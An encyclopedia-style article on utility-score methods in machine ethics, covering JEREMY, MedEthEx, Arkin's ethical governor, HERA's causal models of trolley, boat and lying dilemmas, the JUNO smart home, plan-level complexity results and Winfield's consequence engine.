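# Utility-score methods for ethical action selection by autonomous agents

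## How an agent gives actions an ethical score

Utility-score methods let autonomous machines take ethics into account when choosing what to do. The machine gives each possible action a numerical score for how ethically acceptable it is, then takes the action with the best score. The score depends on who the action would harm or benefit, and by how much. The methods belong to machine ethics, a field that took shape in the early 2000s and studies how machines themselves behave, whereas computer ethics mostly studies how people use them. Researchers have tried the methods on tabletop and humanoid robots and in programs that only give advice.

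### Agents, utility and consequences

An autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or program that selects its own actions without a person approving each one. Definitions vary. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once and its output normally has no effect on its later input, but a thermostat does, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as a risk of defining anything. AI companies have since applied the word to language models. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) quotes Anthropic's definition of an agent as a system whose language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Scoring methods do not depend on which definition is used. They need a system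 that must choose among several available actions, a step called action selection.

An ethical score is a number that represents how ethically acceptable an action or its outcome is. A score that measures how good or bad the consequences are is also called a utility. The idea comes from consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The best-known version, act utilitarianism, holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry divides the classic form of this theory into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, so a designer can adopt some without the others. For example, a designer whose robot scores collisions drops the claim that only pleasure and pain matter.

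Current work still links numbers to consequentialism. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) finds that a designer who shapes the behaviour of a reward-learning agent by putting numerical values on outcomes tends to end up with a consequentialist agent. It also points out that no ethical theory is accepted widely enough for engineers simply to implement it.

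*Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), by the philosopher James Moor, sorts machines by the role ethics plays in how they work. An ethical impact agent merely has ethical effects, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and often caps daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and reasons with them, so it can handle varied situations and resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, like a normal adult. Moor thought the field should aim for explicit agents, which are sophisticated enough to be useful "but not so sophisticated that they might never exist". The roboticist Alan Winfield says researchers have only begun to build explicit agents, and he sees a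 "huge gulf" between them and full agents.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, count scoring robots as explicit agents, and *ApplE* (2025), a machine-readable vocabulary of applied ethics, still uses Moor's label for systems that reason with it. The label does not quite fit scoring robots. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, observes that the designer chooses the utility function and the way of calculating consequences, while the agent only maximises what it is given. On his account, the ethical theory belongs to the designer, and the agent need only behave in a way that people would consider ethical in a human being. A robot that adds up harms processes ethical information, but it cannot check whether the values are right.

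### The scoring loop

Suppose a care robot works in an elderly man's flat. His painkiller is due, but he is on the phone to his daughter. The robot first lists its options: interrupt him now, wait until the call ends, or message a nurse who can bring the tablet in quietly. It will score only the actions on this list, so it can't choose a better one that the list leaves out.

Next the robot needs to predict the effects of each option and score them. The effects and values below are invented, but the scale comes from JEREMY, an early program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006). Each effect on a person has a value from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable) and a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. An action's score is the sum of value times likelihood for everyone it affects.

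| Action | Effect | Value × likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt now | Spoils the call for the man and for his daughter | (−1 × 0.8) + (−1 × 0.5) | −1.3 |
| Wait until the call ends | The man's pain returns | −2 × 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Message a nurse | The nurse has to leave other work | −1 × 0.8 | −0.8 |

The robot selects the action with the highest score, so it waits. Every score is negative, but only their order affects the choice. The robot then repeats the loop. Ten minutes later the man is still talking, and the robot now estimates the likelihood of pain at 0.5. The score for waiting drops to −1.0, so the robot messages the nurse.

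Working systems follow much the same cycle. Dennis and Fisher describe a care robot, tested in a simulator, that continually chooses among six actions, including charging itself, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of a problem.

### Where the consequences come from, and how the agent ranks them

Predicting an action's consequences and ranking them are separate tasks, and a designer can change one without changing the other.

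To give an agent the consequences of each action, the designer can list them in advance. For example, the designer writes into the care robot's model that waiting may bring the pain back, and that this outcome scores −2. Causal agency models work this way, using equations to connect true-or-false variables for actions and consequences. Alternatively, the agent can simulate the consequences with a consequence engine, a component that runs each candidate action forward from the current situation and passes the predicted outcomes on for evaluation. If the care robot could have predicted a long phone call, it would have used the higher likelihood of pain in the first round and messaged the nurse straight away.

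Each source has its own weakness. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, criticizes one system that uses listed consequences because a person must build the causal model beforehand and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change. Simulation can cover situations that nobody wrote down, but it predicts only the effects that the simulator represents. Dennis and Fisher think it can predict safety outcomes but cannot help establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy. For example, a simulator might well predict how long the robot takes to reach the phone, but it may not predict whether the man would mind.

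The second job, ranking, can also be done in different ways. The result in the table came from adding up. With the same facts, a designer could instead give pain strict priority over annoyance, so that annoyance counts only between options that are equal on pain. Waiting is the only option that carries a risk of pain, so it is ruled out, however small the risk. Messaging the nurse causes less annoyance than interrupting, so the robot messages the nurse in the first round. Another designer might test the options against a rule, such as never interrupting a private conversation except in an emergency. This rule excludes interrupting but permits both waiting and messaging, so the robot needs some further way to choose between them.

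An agent that gives some considerations strict priority over others can still be consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that ranks violations of rights as worse than any other loss. Under this theory, no amount of happiness can justify a violation, but whether an act is right still depends on its results, and a violation is permitted if it prevents others. A rule about the act itself, such as a ban on lying whatever the result, does depart from consequentialism.

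Existing systems cover every combination of source and ranking. In JEREMY, the user enters the effects instead of the designer, and the program adds them up. ETHAN, a program that Dennis and colleagues applied to unmanned aircraft, receives flight plans already labelled with the ethical principles they would violate and orders the plans by those violations. Winfield's group built robots that use a consequence engine and a weighted sum.

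| | Added up into one number | Put in order by priority or rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequences supplied in advance** | JEREMY: value times likelihood, summed over people | ETHAN: plans ordered by the principles they violate |
| **Consequences simulated** | Consequence engine: weighted sum of closeness to danger and to the goal | Verified consequence engine: outcomes compared by severity and by who suffers, human or robot |

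The bottom row is the best evidence that the two jobs can be separated. To verify the first consequence-engine system mathematically, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced its numerical evaluation with logical comparisons between outcomes, but kept the idea of judging actions by their predicted outcomes.

The separation also matters when something goes wrong. Someone who sees the care robot message the nurse cannot tell whether it predicted a long call or gives pain priority over everything else. If the choice was bad, the fix is a better forecast in the first case and a different ranking in the second.

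### From Bentham's calculus to the ethical governor

Adding up is the oldest of the rankings. In *Principles of Morals and Legislation*, an eighteenth-century founding text of utilitarianism, Bentham listed seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, how soon it comes, the chance that more of the same kind follows, the chance that the opposite kind does not, and the number of people it reaches. To assess an act, one starts with a single person, values each pleasure and pain the act would cause them, including later ones, and subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. One then repeats this for everyone else whose interests are at stake and adds up the results. Philosophers call this method the hedonic calculus.

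Bentham wrote that "it is not to be expected that this process should be strictly pursued" before every moral judgment, though one might keep it in view. Philosophers now distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which act is right, from a decision procedure, which is how someone actually chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but the golfer does not calculate forces before the shot. Utilitarians regularly argue that most people should not calculate utilities in most circumstances, because they are too likely to get the answer badly wrong.

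A scoring agent applies the criterion as a procedure before every action. Anderson and colleagues thought a machine might do this better than a person, provided it has the data a human would need, because a program can do the arithmetic strictly, without partiality, and consider every possible action. Most of the difficulty is in getting that data. The care robot's sums are trivial, but it is hard to know that the likelihood of pain is 0.2 and not 0.5. A designer who accepts consequences as the criterion doesn't have to build an agent that calculates them. If robots with fixed rules cause less harm than robots that predict and add up consequences, the designer has reason to use fixed rules.

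Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented their first prototypes at a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. In one of them, JEREMY, the user describes an action, names a person it affects, and estimates roughly how pleasant or unpleasant the effect would be and how likely. The user repeats this for each person and each action. The program then shows the action with the greatest net pleasure, and if several tie, it treats them as equally right. JEREMY keeps three of Bentham's seven circumstances: intensity, certainty and the number of people affected. It is not an autonomous agent, because people supply every consequence and decide what to do with the answer. The symposium's contents list (AAAI, 2005) also includes a paper on Utilibot, a project for a mobile robot run on utilitarian lines.

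The group soon gave up pure utilitarianism. Most ethicists think it conflicts with moral intuition because it can permit killing one person to save five. Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, any of which a stronger duty can override. Their next program, MedEthEx, gave advice on whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment. It rated each action from −2 to 2 on the duties involved and learned from ethicists' verdicts which patterns of ratings make one action preferable to another. Four training cases produced a principle that covered the other 14 possible cases. The group had rejected a weighted sum of duties as too crude to express how duties relate. The method of ranking actions was therefore completely different, but people still typed in the facts of each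 case.

At about the same time, Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which was working on autonomous weapons, combined rules with scoring in what it called an ethical governor. The governor is an ethical layer, a separate part of the control system that evaluates proposed actions and can block or replace them. Dennis and Fisher report that researchers generally credit the governor as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, although JEREMY is older.

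When the rest of the system proposes lethal force, the governor turns the available information into logical statements and tests them against prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the action if it violates a prohibition or leaves the obligations unmet. If the action passes, the governor searches through weapons and release positions, discards any position that would break a prohibition, and selects the one that would neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If the damage is still too high for the military importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons remain it returns a failure. Reducing collateral damage therefore cannot compensate for violating a prohibition, whereas in a plain sum a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm.

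Arkin's group tested this on scenarios that supplied the necessary information in advance, and acknowledged a "major assumption" that a robot could tell targets apart accurately in battle. Nallur doubts the optimising stage as well. He writes that no known ethical governor could infer whether a response is proportionate, meaning that the harm it causes is in keeping with the objective it achieves.

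## Scoring consequences listed in advance

Arkin's group tested the ethical governor on scenarios that already contained every fact it needed. HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a software library, generalizes this approach. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe how a designer writes a small model of one situation, covering what each action would cause and how good or bad each effect is. The software then applies several ethical rules to the model. HERA is useful for studying ranking because the facts stay the same while the rule changes.

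Most earlier systems either labelled particular actions as forbidden or only maximised utility. Lindner and colleagues wanted a robot to judge actions by several ethical views, partly because more people should accept an action that passes several of them, and partly because the robot can pause and ask a person when the views conflict.

### What the designer writes down

The designer writes the situation down as a causal agency model. In one published example, a care robot's job is to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise and eat healthily. Mr Smith is very unmotivated. The robot could lie and tell him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails, which would get him to exercise.

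| Part of the model | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the agent can do, as true-or-false variables | Lie; refrain |
| Options | The choices open to the agent, each making exactly one action true | Lie, or refrain |
| Consequences | Effects, also as true-or-false variables | False belief; motivation; exercise; health |
| Causal equations | One for each consequence, giving its truth value | See below |
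| Intentions | For each action, the act itself and the effects the agent wants from it | For lying: the lie and health |
| Utilities | Whole numbers, positive for good and negative for bad | False belief −1; health +5; lack of health −5 |

The equations hold the predictions. There are four here:

- false belief := lie
- motivation := false belief
- exercise := motivation
- health := exercise

The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side. If the robot lies, Mr Smith has a false belief, which motivates him, so he exercises and is healthy. If the robot refrains, none of these four consequences occurs. Choosing an action therefore fixes every consequence. An equation can also combine several variables with "and", "or" and "not".

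This works only if the equations contain no loops. Suppose the designer decided that exercise and motivation cause each other, and wrote motivation := exercise and exercise := motivation. Mr Smith could then be motivated and exercising, or neither, and both states would satisfy the equations whatever the robot did. If one of the equations contained a "not", no state would satisfy them. HERA therefore bars any variable from depending on itself, whether directly or through others. The software can then compute the consequences in levels, starting with those that depend only on the action, then those that depend on these, and so on. A designer who wants to model real feedback has to use separate variables for different times, such as Monday's exercise and Tuesday's motivation.

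The designer also specifies the robot's intentions, since HERA does not infer them. HERA requires that the intentions don't contradict each other and that the action has some causal influence on every intended effect.

### Adding up three dilemmas

HERA's utilitarian rule compares totals. An option's total, U, is the sum of the utilities of all the consequences that hold under it. It includes the absence of a consequence if the designer has given that absence a value. An option w is permissible if and only if

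U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every alternative w′.

If two options tie for the highest total, both are permissible.

Lindner and colleagues worked through three dilemmas. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one. The equations are `one dies := switch` and `five die := not switch`. Each outcome's utility is the number of lives involved, negative for deaths and positive for survival, so throwing the switch gives −1 + 5 = +4 and refraining gives +1 − 5 = −4.

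In the second dilemma, an overloaded boat with four people is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, that person dies and the other three live. If they don't, all four drown. Here the equations include an "or": the ship sinks := not throw, the biggest person dies := throw or the ship sinks, and the other three die := the ship sinks. The biggest person's death scores −1 and survival +1, while the other three's deaths score −3 in total and their survival +3. Throwing gives −1 + 3 = +2, and refraining gives −1 − 3 = −4.

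In Mr Smith's case, lying scores −1 + 5 = +4. Not lying scores −5, because he is unhealthy and the designer assigned no value to the absence of a false belief. The rule therefore requires the agent to throw the switch, throw the person overboard and tell the lie.

These totals are not equally reliable. In the trolley case, the ranking holds as long as five deaths are worse than one. Counting survival as well as death only widens the gap between the totals, which would be −1 and −5 with deaths alone. In the boat case, the biggest person's death appears in both totals, so it can't affect the choice, however low the designer scores it. The difference of 6 comes entirely from the other three people. That result depends less on the utilities than on the equation that makes it certain that the boat sinks and everyone aboard drowns.

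The lie is harder to score, because the designer can't compare a false belief with poor health by counting lives. With these values, the robot may lie as long as the false belief is scored no lower than −10. If the designer had given lack of health a value of 0 instead of −5, the limit would be −5. The scores also depend on the assumption that Mr Smith believes the robot and would never exercise without the lie. A designer who thinks lying is wrong in itself can assign the −1 to the act instead of the false belief, but the utilitarian rule adds up only consequences, so the −1 drops out and the lie's total rises to +5.

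### The same models under two other rules

HERA's version of the Pareto principle permits every option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it has all the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. The principle doesn't add up utilities, and it depends only on whether each utility is positive or negative, not on its size.

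In the trolley case, neither option dominates, so both are permissible. Throwing the switch saves the five, but refraining lets the one person live. Both options are also permissible in the lying case, because lying makes Mr Smith healthy but creates a false belief, and refraining does neither. In the boat case, refraining has no good consequences, and the biggest person dies either way. That death is the only bad consequence of throwing the person overboard. Throwing is therefore no worse in any respect and better for the other three people, so the Pareto principle forbids refraining.

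Lindner and colleagues mention preliminary results from a psychological study in which people found a dilemma morally difficult exactly when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed. By that pattern, people would find the trolley and lie dilemmas difficult, but not the boat dilemma.

The principle of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic theology, does look at how a result comes about. It accepts harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means. HERA turns it into five conditions, all of which an action must meet:

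1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The consequences that the act causes are good on balance.

To test for means, the software uses the but-for definition of cause, under which X causes Y if both happen and Y would not have happened without X. The software sets X to false, keeps the other equations unchanged and recomputes Y.

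Lying itself has utility 0, so it is neutral. The robot intends Mr Smith's health, which is good, and does not intend the false belief. The net utility is +4. To test whether the false belief is a means to health, the software sets the variable for that belief to false and follows the equations. There is then no motivation, and hence no exercise and no health. This bad consequence is therefore a means to the good one, so double effect forbids the lie. If the designer had assigned the −1 to the act of lying, the act would also fail the first condition.

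The switch case passes. Throwing the switch is neutral, the bystander intends only to save the five, and the balance is again +4. The one person's death is a side effect, because the five still live when the software sets that death to false. Their survival depends only on the switch being thrown.

More surprisingly, double effect permits throwing the person overboard in the boat case. Without the throw, the ship would have sunk and the person would have drowned anyway, so by the but-for test the throw does not cause the death. Nor is the death a means to saving the others in this model, because the boat stays afloat once the person is out of it, dead or alive. The consequences caused by the throw therefore add up to +3, with the death left out. Few people would describe the case that way. The verdict comes from a simple definition of cause, and Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate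 ones exist.

| Rule | Switch | Refrain | Throw overboard | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |

Refraining causes nothing in these models, so the principle of double effect yields no verdict on it, although the paper's text sometimes calls it permissible. Whether refraining counts as a cause depends on how the designer writes the equations. "Five die := not switch" and "five die := refrain" predict the same deaths and give the same utilitarian total, but under the second equation refraining causes the deaths and the agent is responsible for them.

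### Means, intentions and who bears the loss

Critics of utilitarianism object that a utility total leaves out how a result comes about, what the agent intended and who suffers for it. HERA's scores support the first objection, because throwing the switch and lying to Mr Smith both score +4 even though one of them achieves its result through a harm.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models two trolley cases: the switch case and the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man onto the track. In both cases, acting scores +4 and not acting scores −4, yet many people accept the switch and reject the push. The principle of double effect distinguishes the cases because the designer has marked pushing as bad in itself, and because the man's death is a means of saving the five, who would die if he did not end up on the track.

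In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) formalise the property that the critics dislike: if two plans lead to the same final state, a rule must permit both or neither. They prove that utilitarianism satisfies this condition. A utilitarian agent can therefore take the means into account only if they affect the final state.

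How much that can matter is clear from a medical example in Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, which presents another system that works from listed effects. A doctor must choose between three experimental treatments for groups of 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Cured minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|
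| Alpha | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | +5 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | +20 |

Under gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who died. Act utilitarianism permits only gamma. The doctrine of double effect rules out gamma because gamma uses deaths to save lives. It also rules out alpha, which does more harm than good, so it permits only beta.

Utilitarians can reply that the designer decides which goods the total counts, and can include more than cures. Berreby and colleagues partly illustrate this by rerunning the same example with respect for the right to life as the good. Everyone whom a treatment affects without killing them now counts in its favour, including patients it leaves unchanged. Alpha scores 80 − 20 = 60, beta 50 and gamma 40, so the utilitarian rule now permits only alpha, which reverses the earlier result although the rule and the medical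 facts are the same.

A designer can do the same for the lie by adding a consequence for manipulating Mr Smith. A penalty of 10 would bring the lie down to −6, below the −5 for refraining. But higher stakes, such as a heart attack instead of poor fitness, would outweigh the penalty and make the lie permissible again, whereas double effect forbids it whatever the benefit. Utilitarians see this flexibility as an advantage, because an absolute rule will sometimes permit a disaster to avoid a small wrong.

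Minimum standards are another way to stop a large gain on one value from offsetting a loss on another. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) sets out a scheme in which an outcome is acceptable only if it meets a minimum standard on every value the agent holds. In the paper's worked example, the agent requires at least 1 on one value and 2 on another, so it accepts an outcome that scores 1 and 3 but rejects one that scores 2 and 1. The agent still judges consequences, but it no longer looks for the highest total.

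The question of who bears the loss is harder for HERA, because its 2017 models do not contain people. "Five die" is a single variable with a value of −5. If throwing any one of the four people out of the boat would keep it afloat, there would be four options at +2 each, and neither the total nor the Pareto principle would give a reason to pick the biggest person over anyone else. The models also treat Mr Smith's case like the trolley's, although Mr Smith gets both the false belief and the better health, while the person on the sidetrack is killed and gets nothing in return. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and in 2018 Lindner and Bentzen added the affected people to the models to formalise Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means.

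Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, built HERA's utilitarian and Kantian rules into JUNO, a program that runs a simulated smart home. The Kantian rule permits an action if everyone it uses as a means also benefits from one of its goals. When the children are noisy and a parent wants quiet, the home can switch on the games console to keep the children occupied. Under the utilitarian rule, it does so whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. Under the Kantian rule, it does so only for the presents, since the children will benefit from those. It leaves the console off if the parent wants to watch television, even when the children are allowed to play, because switching it on would use them for someone else's benefit.

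But the Kantian rule can only veto actions. On a quiet evening it vetoes nothing, so a home using only this rule is as likely to evacuate everyone as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore used the utilitarian rule to choose among the actions that the Kantian rule permits.

Comparing totals has a practical advantage because an agent has to do something, and a rule that compares totals always permits at least one option. Of the five principles that Limarga and colleagues compared, only utilitarianism guarantees this, while the others can reject every available plan.

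Utilitarians also reply that tests for means are fragile. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a version of the smart home that used double effect. There is a fire at night, and the home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. The designers gave safety a value of +10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity. Turning on the lights and evacuating scores +9, far more than any other option, so the designers expected the home to do it. It did not, because having the lights on had a negative value and was necessary for getting people out, and so counted as a harm used as a means.

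The original JUNO team could not agree on what to do about this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to a side effect, and the means are harmless. The total is +9 under either description, so an agent that uses totals would evacuate the house both times. But whether the double-effect agent saves the people inside depends on which variable is assigned the −1 for electricity use.

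Intentions have a similar weakness in these systems. HERA takes the robot's intentions from a list the designer writes, whereas a person's intentions are a fact about that person. If the designer added the false belief to this list, the lie would fail another of the double-effect conditions, even though the robot's actions and their effects would be the same. Dennis and colleagues found that users struggled to list the goals of each action, so JUNO derives them from the goals of the whole system and the causal equations.

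On balance, the objection to a plain total succeeds. HERA's sum does not distinguish between a harm that is the means of saving people and one that is a side effect of saving them, and many people think that difference matters. A designer can build the distinction into the utilities, but has to notice the need for it and decide how much weight to give it. Double effect includes the distinction, but its verdicts depend on details of the causal model that people easily get wrong. Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved the smart-home model without seeing the problem. The team did have a way to check, called model checking, which automatically tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a model. Dennis and colleagues had used it to prove that both the utilitarian and the Kantian homes always evacuate in a fire.

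A simpler problem with fixed utilities is that the right value can depend on the time of day. JUNO also dealt with this, by having the designer attach a condition to each set of values. The program switches to the set whose condition is true, so this helps only with circumstances that the designer thought of. In one example, having the lights off is worth +1, and poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep.

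### When the agent is unsure what is good

The methods described so far assume that the robot knows how good or bad everything is. Lindner and colleagues relaxed that assumption by giving the robot several models of what is good or bad, each with a probability. In their example, Cake or Death, a robot doesn't know whether it should bake people a cake or kill three of them. Cakes may be good (+1) or bad (−1), and the deaths may be good (+3) or bad (−3). The robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for each of the four resulting models.

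The robot then watches how people react. The designer assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and the reverse for criticism. The robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by the likelihood of the reaction it saw and rescaling them to sum to 1.

| Model | At the start | After praise for a cake | After criticism of a death |
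|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Only cakes good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Only deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Both good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

To judge an action, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which a given rule permits it. Under the utilitarian rule, baking is permissible in the two models where deaths are bad, so it starts at 0.5. The praise for the cake leaves it at 0.5, because deaths carry three times the weight of cakes in every model and the result depends only on whether killing is good or bad. After the criticism of a death, baking rises to 0.8 and killing falls to 0.2.

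The principle of double effect, by contrast, applies to each action separately, so the praise alone raises baking to 0.8, while killing stays at 0.5 until the robot sees the criticism. The Pareto principle is more permissive, with final values of 0.96 for baking and 0.36 for killing. Lindner and colleagues suggest that researchers could test whether human utilitarians learn less from news about the lesser good.

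The result is a degree of confidence that an action is permissible, not an expected score. Two actions that are equally likely to be permissible get the same number, even if a mistake about one would be terrible and a mistake about the other would hardly matter. The scheme also accounts only for uncertainty about values and treats the causal equations, which people still have to write, as certain. Other systems learn the values from many more human judgments.

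The group put HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, which talks about dilemmas instead of acting in them. HERA identifies which conditions of a rule an action meets or breaks, and IMMANUEL expresses the result in a sentence with matching gestures. It can explain, for example, that double effect rules out a lie because the lie would use a bad means. Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017), in *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, had people discuss with it whether a particular lie was permissible. The robot first signalled that it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever view the person took and asked for a justification. The HERA team thinks that such conversations help some people become aware of their own moral standards.

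In a 2018 pilot study that Lindner summarises in *Felix Lindner Publications*, 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining a moral dilemma and its decision. Those who did not already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action when it expressed uncertainty. One reason for giving HERA several rules was to let a robot signal uncertainty when the rules conflict, but this result suggests that people may blame the robot more when it does.

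### Judging whole plans

HERA evaluates one action at a time, but most useful tasks take several steps, some of which can look wrong in isolation. Suppose a care robot takes away a man's walking frame for an hour to repair it. He is worse off during that hour, so a utilitarian rule applied to each step separately would forbid the repair. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore apply the rules to a whole plan, a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In their version of utilitarianism, a plan is permissible if no reachable state has a higher total utility than the plan's final state. This rule can permit the repair despite the early loss.

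Because only the final state counts, a harm that the agent causes and later repairs is left out of the sum. If the man spends the hour in distress but has recovered by the end, his distress does not affect the score. A designer who wants it to count must add a fact such as "the man has been in distress", which becomes true when his distress begins and stays true.

Causes are also harder to identify in a plan than in a single action. For a single action, the software checks what would have happened without it. In a plan, two actions may each be enough for the same result. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that switches on an electric light and also lights a candle so that someone can see an object. The object is still visible if either action is removed, so neither seems to be the means of seeing it. The software has to remove both to show that the light mattered. Removing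 every action of the same kind does not always work, however. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while removing one changes it.

The do-no-harm principle forbids an agent to cause harm. Under this principle, a plan is permissible only if every harm in the final state would remain no matter which of the plan's actions were left out. The software therefore has to try every combination of omitted actions. A plan with 20 actions has just over a million such combinations, and each further action doubles the number. The test for harm as a means works the same way, but removes effects instead of actions.

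Lindner and colleagues worked out how hard these checks are in the worst case:

| Rule for judging a plan | What the software must check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology: no action in the plan is bad in itself | Each action once | Polynomial time |
| Do-no-harm; double effect | Combinations of the plan's own actions or effects | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism; Asimov's first law | Everything that any other plan could achieve | PSPACE-complete |

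Polynomial time means that the work grows manageably with the length of the plan, and for deontology it grows only in proportion to that length. For a co-NP-complete problem, a plan that breaks the rule always has a short proof that it does, namely the combination that exposes the harm, but no known method always finds that proof quickly. PSPACE-complete problems, which include planning itself, are at least as hard, and researchers generally believe they are harder.

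Utilitarianism is thus among the easiest rules to compute for a single choice but among the hardest for a plan. The bystander at the switch compares only two totals because the designer listed two options. A planner has no such list. To show that its plan is the best, it must show that no other sequence of actions leads to a better outcome, which is as hard as solving the planning problem from scratch. Double effect requires only that the final state be good on balance, so the software can judge a plan without comparing it with alternatives. These are worst-case results, and a household robot with a handful of actions could still check every possibility. For larger problems, a utilitarian agent would have to settle for the best plan it had found.

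Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction, takes as much computation to apply as utilitarianism and is less useful in a dilemma. Lindner and colleagues formalise the law so that a plan is impermissible if it ends in a harm that some other plan would have avoided. In both trolley cases, every plan leads to a death that another plan would have avoided, so the law forbids every option, including doing nothing.

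A designer who uses planning must still choose the values. Limarga and colleagues describe a robot in a burning building that can evacuate the employees, put out the fire and call the fire department, in any order. The employees will be injured unless the robot evacuates them first, and the damage grows for as long as the fire burns. If only injuries count, the utilitarian rule permits five plans, all of which begin with the evacuation. If the designer adds a value for the building and combines the two into one number, plans that start with putting out the fire, and so leave the employees injured, can also become permissible. Giving safety strict priority over damage leaves two plans, both of which evacuate the employees and then immediately put out the fire. A rule that forbids every avoidable harm and treats injury and damage equally permits no plan, because the robot cannot do both the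 evacuation and the firefighting first.

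## Simulating what each action would lead to

HERA can weigh only the consequences that a designer has written into its model. That is enough for a robot that discusses dilemmas, but a robot moving among people meets a new arrangement of people and hazards every few seconds, and nobody can write equations for all of them. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that works out the consequences itself, using a consequence engine that simulates each possible action before the robot moves.

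Engineers had long used internal models to control machines, but these were mostly equations for the machine alone that treated the outside world as disturbances. A consequence engine also simulates the machine's surroundings and any people or other robots there, so it can predict what will happen to them.

### One cycle of the engine

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. One cycle goes like this:

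1. A tracking component reports where the robot and everyone nearby are and how they are moving, and the simulator sets up a matching copy of the scene.
2. The simulator runs one candidate action for a fixed length of time. The simulated robot uses a copy of the real robot's controller, so it reacts to obstacles as the real one would. The others in the scene move too.
3. An evaluator rates the danger that the result poses to the robot and to each of the others.
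4. The simulator returns to the starting scene and runs the next action, until it has tried them all.
5. A safety and ethics rule compares the ratings. The engine then passes the actions, with weights, to the controller, which selects one.

The next cycle starts from fresh positions and keeps nothing from the previous one. The designer's values enter only through the ratings in step 3 and the rule in step 5, since the other steps are prediction.

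In its simplest form, the engine only separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, gives the example of a robot with a wall to its left and a hole straight ahead. The robot would hit the wall if it went left and the bottom of the hole if it went straight on. Going right and standing still are both safe, so the engine passes them to the controller, which chooses going right because that brings the robot closer to its destination. But if every action were unsafe, the robot would have nothing to choose from, so Winfield proposed rating how dangerous each outcome is.

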